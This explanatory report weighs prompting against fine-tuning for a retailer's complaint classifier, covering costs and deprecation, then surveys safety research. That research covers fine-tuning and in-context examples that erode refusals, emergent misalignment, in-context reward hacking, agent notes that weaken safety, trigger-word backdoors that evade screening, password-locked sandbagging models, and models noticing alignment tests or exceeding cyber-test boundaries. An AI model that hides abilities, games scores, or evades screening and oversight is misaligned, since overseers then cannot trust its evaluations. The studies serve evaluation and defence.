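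With less traffic, caching can cost more than it saves. If complaints arrive once an hour, the cache entry can expire before the next one, and the retailer pays 12.5 cents per complaint instead of 10. OpenAI also offers a 12-hour cache with writes at $5 per million tokens. With it, 24 hourly complaints need about two writes and 22 reads, which cost 61 cents, compared with $2.40 without caching and $3 with the 30-minute cache.

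Very long prompts cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that input and cache rates for Astra, a larger model than Sol, double above 272,000 input tokens. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Sol*, reports the same threshold for Sol and says the higher rate applies to the whole request. Without caching, a prompt with 1,000 of the retailer's examples would cost 50 cents, while one with 1,100 would cross the threshold and cost $1.10.

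### Why the opening has to stay the same

From a transformer's second layer onwards, the numbers it computes for a token depend on the tokens before it. If the retailer changes the first line of its prompt, the saved numbers for all 200 examples are wrong, even though the examples haven't changed. A prompt that starts with today's date needs a new cache entry every day, and one that starts with the exact time can never reuse an old one. The examples should come first and the new complaint last.

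Even that order isn't always enough. On OpenAI's automatic setting, the saved section runs to the end of the latest message, which here includes the new complaint. The next request contains a different complaint, so it doesn't match the saved section. The retailer would then pay the write rate on every request, which costs more than not caching. To prevent this, OpenAI lets the developer put a marker, called an explicit breakpoint, right after the examples.

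Caching requires a fixed opening, so it doesn't help if the retailer fetches the 20 most similar examples for each complaint, because the prompt changes every time. Those 20 examples take 5,000 tokens, which cost one cent at the ordinary rate, twice as much as reading all 200 examples from the cache. Retrieval is cheaper only with fewer than ten examples.

| What the model reads besides the complaint | Cost per 100,000 requests |
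|---|---|
| 200 examples, GPT-6.2 Sol, no caching | $10,000 |
| The same, with a cache write on every request | $12,500 |
| The same, with one cache write a day for a year | $544 |
| 20 fetched examples, GPT-6.2 Sol, no caching | $1,000 |
| 200 examples, GPT-6 Luna, no caching | $500 |
| The same, with one cache write a day for a year | $52 |

GPT-6 Luna is OpenAI's cheapest current model, so the last two rows are relevant only if it sorts complaints well enough.

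A short prompt can cost more than a longer one, because OpenAI doesn't cache openings of fewer than 1,024 tokens. On Sol, a 600-token instruction costs 0.12 cents per request. If the retailer adds examples to bring it to 1,024 tokens, reading it from the cache costs about 0.01 cents per request.

OpenAI describes one customer that used a fixed set of instructions and examples to judge conversations, and got about 70% of its input tokens from the cache. The retailer should get a higher share, since its examples make up nearly all of each prompt. Each percentage point of the example tokens that OpenAI has to write to the cache again instead of reading from it adds $120 per 100,000 requests.

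### When training pays for itself

With fine-tuning, the retailer pays to process the examples once, during training. If T is the cost of training, N the number of requests and s the saving on each request, fine-tuning is cheaper when

T < N × s

and it breaks even at N = T/s. This assumes that the two methods are equally accurate, which depends partly on the number of examples.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed training for GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens, though only existing fine-tuning customers could still train it. Three passes through the retailer's examples would cost $3.75. If the only saving counted is the cost of including the examples in each prompt, fine-tuning would break even after 38 requests compared with Sol without caching, or 750 compared with Sol with caching.

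The result is different if the alternative is Luna, which OpenAI recommends to customers who are losing GPT-4.1. For 100,000 requests, processing the complaints and all the cached examples with Luna would cost about $51, ignoring cache writes. The tuned GPT-4.1 would need only the complaints, which would cost $30 at its input price of $3 per million tokens. Fine-tuning would therefore break even after about 18,000 requests. A tuned GPT-4.1 mini would reduce the $30 to $8, but at this scale the retailer's decision shouldn't depend on token prices, because an hour of an engineer's time costs more than the whole difference.

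A small open-weight model needs a machine to run on, so the condition becomes

T + H < N × s

where H is the cost of hosting over the same period. Suppose the retailer rents a chip for $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year, and spends $5,000 on staff time to train and test the model. (Both figures are assumptions. The H100 in Couch's example costs about five times as much.) The total for the first year is $13,760. Against Sol without caching, the model breaks even at about 138,000 requests a year. With caching, it needs 2.75 million, or around 7,500 a day. The retailer has 274 a day, so it should stay with the prompt.

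Hosting the tuned model costs much less if the complaints can wait until night, since one hour of the chip each night comes to $365 a year. But OpenAI charges half price for requests that can wait, so the retailer's prompt with caching would cost about $270 a year. The tuned model would be slightly more expensive even after the first year, when the $5,000 is already spent.

These break-even points change quickly. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 OpenAI replaced its mid-priced and cheap models with versions that cost half as much or less. The cached rate for the Sol line fell from $0.40 to $0.20 per million tokens, then to $0.10 by 12 October, after what OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as another 50% cut. In three weeks, the break-even point for the retailer's own machine therefore rose from 688,000 requests a year to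 2.75 million. A team that signed a year's contract for a chip in mid-September would have relied on prices that were out of date a month later.

### Waiting for the first token

A model has to process its whole prompt before it can write the first token of an answer. When the answer is only the name of a queue, this processing can be a large part of the wait. Caching lets the model skip the part of the prompt it has already processed, which can reduce the delay before the first token by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. A fine-tuned model only has to process the 100-token complaint, so it can start quickly without a cache.

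Caching doesn't make the model write faster or shorten the reasoning that some models do before they answer. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Sol's API rejects requests to turn reasoning off, so that model always does some. A small tuned model that writes the label straight away could have a clear speed advantage.

OpenAI also entitles a developer with a valid cache entry to a lower price but doesn't guarantee a shorter wait. The saved computation is on individual machines, and above about 15 requests a minute, OpenAI may send some requests to a machine that doesn't have it. So the retailer may get the slowest answers when it receives the most complaints, such as on the day a delivery company goes on strike. After a quiet night, the retailer can send a request that fills the cache without producing an answer, so that the first customer of the day doesn't have to wait for this computation.

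Cached tokens still count towards the number of tokens a customer may send per minute. If the limit were a million and each prompt contained 50,000 tokens of examples, the retailer could sort about 20 complaints a minute, compared with thousands using a tuned model under the same limit.

### When the base model shuts down

A fine-tuned model on a provider's service lasts only as long as its base model. In April 2026, OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models to shut down on 23 October. By mid-November, these models were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025, so no customer can have used a fine-tuned version for much more than 18 months.

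Customers with a tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 got less warning. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that these models would shut down in three months, although its policy normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. If the retailer tuned GPT-4.1 on 6 January 2027, the last day for new training jobs, it could use the result for eight days and would get back the $3.75 but not the value of the work.

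Models used with prompts are also shut down. GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, will itself shut down on 1 April 2027. A customer who switches to it on the last possible day in October will have just over five months before having to switch again. The customer can send the same prompt to the next model, whereas a fine-tuning customer must find another model that the provider allows it to train and pay for the training again. The sorted complaints are still useful in both cases, as long as the retailer has kept its own copy. It should also keep a copy of the prompt, because OpenAI plans to close its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026.

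OpenAI advises customers who change models to run typical requests on both and compare the answers, delay and cost. The answers are worth testing because optimised prompts have had mixed results when moved between models. The cost can rise even if the answers stay the same, because from GPT-6.2 onwards OpenAI places text from a request's top-level instructions field after the new input and always charges the full input price for it. If the retailer had put its examples in that field and was reading them from the cache, upgrading could raise their cost from half a cent to ten cents per request. Moving them to another part of the request would restore the lower price.

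An open-weight model has no shutdown date, so the retailer can run the same tuned weights for as long as it has a machine for them and doesn't have to test a replacement on a provider's schedule.

### Who receives the examples

With the prompt, the retailer sends OpenAI the same 200 complaints 100,000 times, whereas fine-tuning requires sending them only once, as a training file. OpenAI receives every new complaint under either method. Sending the 200 complaints once is not necessarily safer, because exposure also depends on how long the data lasts and who can extract it.

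OpenAI's cache holds numbers computed from the text, not the text itself. OpenAI says it may store these numbers in encrypted form, keeps them for at most 24 hours and doesn't share them between organisations. These limits may not apply to OpenAI's other records of a request. Customers can't clear the cache themselves.

People who share an organisation's account could still use the cache to learn about each other's prompts. If a software company sorts complaints for several retailers through one account, one retailer could send a guess at a competitor's text and see whether OpenAI had already cached it. OpenAI suggests giving each customer a separate cache key to prevent this. The software company would then pay for a separate cache write for each retailer, even if all the retailers used the same examples.

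Any data a fine-tuned model memorises stays in it for as long as the model runs. If a customer asks a retailer to erase a complaint, the retailer can delete it from the prompt, and the next request won't include it. With a fine-tuned model, the retailer would have to train a new version without the complaint and delete the old one. Removing names and order numbers beforehand reduces the privacy risk with both methods.

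OpenAI also charges more for privacy. Customers who agreed to share data with OpenAI paid half as much to use a tuned o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. For models released since March 2026, OpenAI charges 10% more to process requests in a chosen region, which would raise the retailer's cost from $10,000 to $11,000. If the retailer runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, it doesn't need to send the examples or the new complaints to another company. A hospital or a law firm may find that privacy worth $13,760 a year, even if running its own model never saves money on tokens.

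## How context can change a model's safety behaviour

Suppose the retailer now wants its model to write replies to customers as well as sort their complaints. Putting a complaint in the wrong queue causes a delay, but a bad reply could include instructions to repair a lamp while it's plugged in, or another customer's address. Providers train their models to avoid such answers and to refuse harmful requests. Both fine-tuning and prompting can weaken this training, and people disagree about which is the greater risk.

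The argument for prompting is that it doesn't change the model's weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that existing safety measures mostly suit users who can prompt a model but not change it. Staff can also read the prompt, and its effect ends with the session, whereas any damage from fine-tuning stays in the model for every request.

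Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They study agents, which are systems where a model carries out tasks over many steps, often with tools and a file of notes. They object that most safety research tests a model at a single moment, while an agent's notes keep changing as it works. A developer can test a fine-tuned model before customers use it, but can't test the final version of a file of notes that keeps growing.

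### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

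After one pass through Alpaca, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. With Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation.)

This can happen because the training objective L depends only on the answers in the training set, which here contained few or no refusals. A change to the weights that improves the predictions of those answers lowers L by the same amount whether or not it also weakens refusals. Training on the retailer's 200 complaints would not penalise weaker refusals either.

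Qi and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training set when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 such examples cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Larger training steps generally raised the rate more, so a developer who sets the step size above the provider's default should test refusals again.

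These models are old, but *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found a related problem in Qwen and Llama models. Every training answer was appropriate in its own setting, but the trained models behaved the same way in settings where it was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. A retailer that trained a model to give customers the details of their own orders could find that it also gave those details to a neighbour who asked, and checking the training answers one at a time would not reveal the cause.

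### Narrow training with broad effects

A model that has lost some of its refusals does harm mainly when someone asks for something harmful. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and others described in 2025, a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that in the original experiment, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Since the code was the same in both cases, a likelier cause than the code itself is what the examples imply about an assistant that gives bad code to someone who trusts it.

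The same paper found that this character exists in the model before fine-tuning, as a small set of directions in its internal state. Removing these directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This resembles task recognition, since the training seems to select something the model already had. If so, examples in a prompt might select it too.

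Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late, when the model had almost finished learning the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. When they used medical training data instead, early stopping prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

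Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, and no strong run reached the same training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. Both results could be right if the last small reduction in loss causes the misalignment. Early stopping would then work but slightly reduce performance on the task.

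Preparing a model in advance doesn't seem to protect it from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what four models read about AI during their initial training. Some started with much lower rates of misalignment, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

### The same effect from eight examples

Afonin and others reported that examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, without changing the model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested when this happens. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of a user's question followed by reckless financial advice, then asked it one of 64 other questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence,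 to exclude nonsense.

The rate was 30.6%, and 32.3% when the examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical risk, but the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4% on the 35 questions furthest from these subjects. In another test, a user asked about loneliness after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.

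When Liu and colleagues presented the same advice as excerpts from documents, the rates fell below 1%. So to cause the effect, the prompt has to present harmful text as behaviour to continue, not just include it. When they added an instruction to continue the style of the financial documents, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction produced none with harmless documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain much of this, because a model that continues whatever style it reads will also continue a reckless one. Afonin and others similarly describe a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context.

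Other models varied widely. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples and 12.5% after examples of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 did so 1.6% and 6.2% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each of them per test. A model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would still give none in about one in 20 tests of that size.

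More examples didn't make the effect stronger. For one set of financial examples, Gemini's rate was about 40% with two, four or eight examples, 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This was a single set, so the later examples may have been less effective than the first ones. Other research shows that long runs of examples can weaken trained refusals, and *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates can rise or fall as the context grows.

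Gemini's 31% is close to the 27.7% from fine-tuning, but they come from different models and different examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates also depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can count lost ability as misalignment. In their tests of eight models and 13 training datasets, models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same harmful examples, first in the prompt and then separately in fine-tuning, and ask the same questions each time.

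With no examples in its prompt, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 256 attempts, so deleting the examples should end the effect. A system message can also prevent the effect without removing the examples. Liu and colleagues put the harmful text in the user's message, told the model to continue it, and got misaligned answers 40–56% of the time. When they added a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to 0 out of 105 answers in each of four tests. In a separate check, the model could still find facts in text marked this way. But they tested only fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about the system message might find a way around it.

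The retailer can apply this to its own prompt by labelling customers' complaints as data and keeping them separate from any replies the model is supposed to imitate. Staff should check those example replies as carefully as they would check a training file, because a few careless answers about wiring could affect replies on other subjects.

### Feedback with fixed weights

A model's own work can also push it in a bad direction when it revises that work in response to feedback. Suppose the retailer has one model draft a reply and a second model score it, and the first model revises the draft until the score stops rising. If y₁ is the first draft and s₁ its score, the draft after t rounds comes from

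p(y | x, y₁, s₁, …, yₜ, sₜ; θ)

Here θ never changes, but each round adds evidence about what raises the score. If the second model gives higher scores to long apologies, the replies will become more apologetic without helping the customer any more. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied reward hacking with a model that edits essays. The scores can keep rising while the essays, as people would judge them, get no better or get worse. The problem was milder with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but *COBALT* (2026) still found a considerable amount of it in the latest models. When these models received feedback from faulty test cases while writing code, they changed the code to satisfy the faulty tests. Automated prompt search carries the same risk, since it keeps whichever wording scores best.

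A long conversation can change a model's behaviour without any scores. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations in which a model drifted away from its usual character as an assistant and began to reinforce delusions or encourage suicidal thoughts. In some of them the user had tried to cause the drift, while in others it came from the subject being discussed. Limiting how far the model's internal state could move from the assistant's character reduced the harmful behaviour in these case studies. This requires access to the model's internals, so only the provider can do it for a closed model.

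### Notes that outlast the session

When an agent keeps notes, the effect of a prompt can outlast the session. Shao and colleagues tested this with an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, which worked on a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

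This is the closest parallel to fine-tuning on Alpaca. The programming problems weren't harmful, just as Alpaca's questions weren't, and the agent became much more willing to do harm anyway. The models and tests are too different to show which method did more damage. But the agent's weights still contained all their safety training, so keeping the weights fixed clearly didn't protect it. (In the same study, models that trained on their own data became less safe too.)

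In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback each had received, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even though those actions now harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, Gemini suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. A retailer's model might similarly offer unrequested refunds because earlier refunds had earned good ratings. The researchers wrote the records to encourage this behaviour, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often it would happen in normal use.

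Stored preferences can also make a model's decisions worse. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 105 scenarios where notes about a user's personality, such as a wish to save money, didn't apply. The notes still led models to choose worse settings for their tools. For example, a model with the note about saving money might choose the cheapest courier for a replacement part that a customer needs by Friday. The rate of degraded settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across the models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes. Instructions in the prompt and filters for irrelevant notes helped only partly.

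Being able to read D is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems. A note that a manager likes to save money looks harmless, and nobody reading it would predict the late delivery. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can also gradually change what notes mean, so that "prefers email" might become "never phone". It proposes measuring how far the current notes have moved from a reliable original record. The retailer could do a simple version of this by keeping its staff's original decisions and having someone compare the notes with them every month.

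Outsiders may be able to add notes too, since an agent can store text from a website or a customer's message. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), safety filters that examine a single prompt or response largely miss problems that start in stored notes, so the paper tries to trace a change in behaviour back to the notes that caused it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends storing as little as possible and making every entry easy to review and remove. The retailer could let the model propose notes, require staff to approve them and have them expire after a few months. It could also run a fixed set of test requests whenever the notes change, which would provide a checkpoint like the one in fine-tuning.

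### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Some developers try to make a model safe by removing dangerous knowledge from it. They can do this after training, which is called unlearning, or keep the relevant documents out of the training data. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that neither method is enough for a model that can learn from its prompt. If M is the original model and M′ the model without the knowledge, a user may be able to find a prompt u such that

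M′(u, x) ≈ M(x)

so that the cleaned model with the prompt answers a question x much as the original did.

Shumailov and colleagues use tigers to illustrate how context can restore knowledge that was removed from a model. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers but leaves the concepts of cats, size and stripes, because the model needs them to talk about other animals. A user can then define a new word as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers under that name. The developer could prevent this only by removing the other concepts too, which would make the model worse at answering questions about zebras. Even a model that had never read about tigers would have the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that providers still need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, though they expect filtering to have limits too.

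Their paper presents an argument but no experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, they removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats from the training data. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

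Getting around the filter was much easier through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Further training called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, stopped the models from using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and prompting used together.

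This test probably overstates what a prompt can restore. The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract, which meant the model only had to find a fact and repeat it. A dangerous project would require combining many documents and following long procedures, and the best model on *CL-bench* solved fewer than a quarter of such tasks. O'Brien and colleagues add that people who can find the documents could read them without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the model can explain a text its user couldn't otherwise follow, and newer models are better at that.

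The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and give trusted researchers access to it through a database that feeds the prompt. Everyone else would get a model without that knowledge unless they supplied it themselves. Filtering the training data can also remove acceptable documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

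### What providers can check

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can screen each training file before the job starts. Qi and colleagues tested this screening in 2023 with 100 openly harmful training examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the screening in OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not block any of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged a second set of ten examples that contained no openly harmful text. Training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. The Alpaca dataset would also have passed any reasonable screening.

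Testing the finished model catches some of what file screening misses, but a dishonest developer can still hide the damage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that misbehaved mainly when a request contained certain words. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without those words, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% when the words were added.

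When users adapt a model through prompts, the provider can check every request. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that companies that keep their models behind an API can run classifiers on inputs and outputs, or on the model's internal state. They can improve a classifier at any time, and the improvement applies from the next request. A provider can screen requests to a fine-tuned model on its own servers in the same way. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the company that released it can't check the training files or the prompts.

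With constant screening, software also scans every customer's complaint, and it will flag some innocent ones. A filter may classify a complaint about burns from a faulty kettle, or an angry threat to sue, as dangerous if it has no information that the message comes from a shop.

A provider also sees less of an agent's memory than the developer does. If the retailer stores the notes itself, each request contains only the notes that its software fetched. The provider can't tell from them whether a member of staff, the model or a stranger wrote each note, or how it was worded before it was last summarised. The retailer can check both if it has kept the notes' history.

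## Testing and regulating models that can be adapted without training

Governments and AI companies test whether new models could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. An outside evaluator often has the same text-only access as the retailer. If the model does badly on a hacking test, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator's prompt may have failed to bring it out.

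### What a low score can mean

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Write S(u, θ) for the score that a model with weights θ gets with prompt u. An evaluator who tries a few prompts and keeps the best result has measured the first of these three quantities:

best S(u, θ) over the prompts tried ≤ best S(u, θ) over all prompts ≤ best S(u, θ′) over all prompts and nearby weights

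Apart from luck and cheating, a score of 30% shows that the model can do at least that well. It doesn't show how well the most skilful user could do by prompting, or how well someone could do by also fine-tuning the model a little, which changes its parameters from θ to θ′.

A prompt can contain the answers, so a model shouldn't be credited with everything it can do under some prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore count a model as having a capability only if it performs well with some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the capability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. By this standard, GPT-4.1 can't translate Kalamang, though it does so fairly well with a grammar book in its prompt. An evaluator looking for dangerous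 abilities should test models both with and without such documents, because users can paste them in too.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody has a list of the ones that testers missed, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities themselves. They fine-tuned models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion weights learned to write code about as badly as Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion, unless it saw the password. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

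On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one example, so fine-tuning must have restored an ability the model already had, much like task recognition in a prompt. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a whole solution. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning never quite matched the model's performance with the password.

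The examples had to be good. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the fine-tuned model did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of its own hidden ability, no matter how many examples it got. This makes the strongest models hard to test, since people may not be able to write good examples of an ability that exceeds their own. Greenblatt and colleagues say this limitation also weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

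An evaluator doesn't need examples from every subject. Training on 512 examples from one subject usually recovered the ability in others too, even when each had its own password, although results on the multiple-choice questions varied by subject. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest, so an evaluator can't count on harmless examples to bring out a dangerous ability.

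If nobody can write good examples but a program can recognise a right answer, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The method depends on the model getting some answers right at the start. If it gets 10% right, a round produces 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set, but at 0.1% a round produces fewer than one on average, so nearly all of the 64 are wrong answers picked at random. The results roughly fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on code but did worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never found a solution.

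The study provides less evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, so they consider their models a poor test of prompting methods. The locked models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered example. Training on a few hundred examples removed that lock. The experiment doesn't show whether putting the same examples in the prompt might also have worked.

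Guessing the password through prompts isn't realistic. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.3 × 10¹³ three-token passwords, and trying them all at 1,000 requests a second would take more than a thousand years. Fine-tuning doesn't require the password, because it changes how the model answers when the password is absent.

Abilities are rarely hidden this completely in real models. A real model may refuse, misread the format of the question or give a worse answer to a user who seems uneducated, and a better prompt can often fix such problems. Other abilities may be harder to bring out than the ones in this study, where the researchers had specifically trained the model to be good at the hidden task. When they trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Fine-tuning may therefore work less well on a real model than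 it did in this study.

### How much access an evaluator needs

Auditors call text-only access black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that evaluators need more, including the ability to fine-tune a model and examine its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access.

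If customers can only send a model text, they can't use abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so a determined evaluator with the same access can test what they could do. Testing with prompts alone is not enough if the provider sells fine-tuning, if someone might steal the weights, or if the model might deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety risks, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the control samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would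 have missed this. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR, a non-profit that also evaluates models, access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5.

Outside researchers could once fine-tune some of OpenAI's models as ordinary customers. As OpenAI winds down that service, researchers will need a private arrangement to use fine-tuning, the method that worked best for Greenblatt and colleagues. Such arrangements exist for other kinds of testing, and OpenAI has let outside teams evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4.

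Deeper access brings security risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testing partners in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Evaluators sometimes lower safeguards for such tests because refusals would hide a model's hacking ability, but lowered safeguards also make an escape more harmful.

Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at the same time. One person told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

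Evaluators can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, as customers of Google's tuning service do, so fine-tuning access needn't be the most dangerous kind. A provider could offer evaluators the same service for a model that customers can't tune, keep everything on its own servers and delete the tuned model afterwards. Studying the model's internals is harder to arrange this way, though the provider could run the evaluator's software itself.

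### Tests that go out of date

A test result that is accurate at release can also be wrong six months later, because users have found better prompts and built better tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the size of such gains. It converts each one into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the multiple of the original training compute needed to improve the model by the same amount. If a tool raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, and a similar model would need five times the training compute to reach 60% without the tool, the gain is fivefold.

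A review of published results on models from 2023 or earlier found that most of the techniques it covered were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. These figures are out of date because providers have since trained models to use many of the same techniques, such as working with tools. They also include gains from fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so they don't show what prompts and tools can do alone.

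Newer measurements concern the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's playbook cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the harness compressed long sessions into summaries.

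The 59% can't be compared with Davidson and colleagues' fivefold gain, because one measures performance and the other measures training compute. It does show that a single set of weights can have very different scores depending on how much someone is willing to spend. A criminal group might spend more than an evaluator. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which for independent attempts is

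cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

If an attempt to break into a company costs $50 and 2% of attempts succeed, each success costs $2,500 on average. That is a low price, so a 2% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. It says evaluators should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the highest budget tested. It also asks them to test its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent, because many users have it. Testing with Codex is a sensible minimum, but users can build other harnesses, and some will be better for a particular kind of attack.

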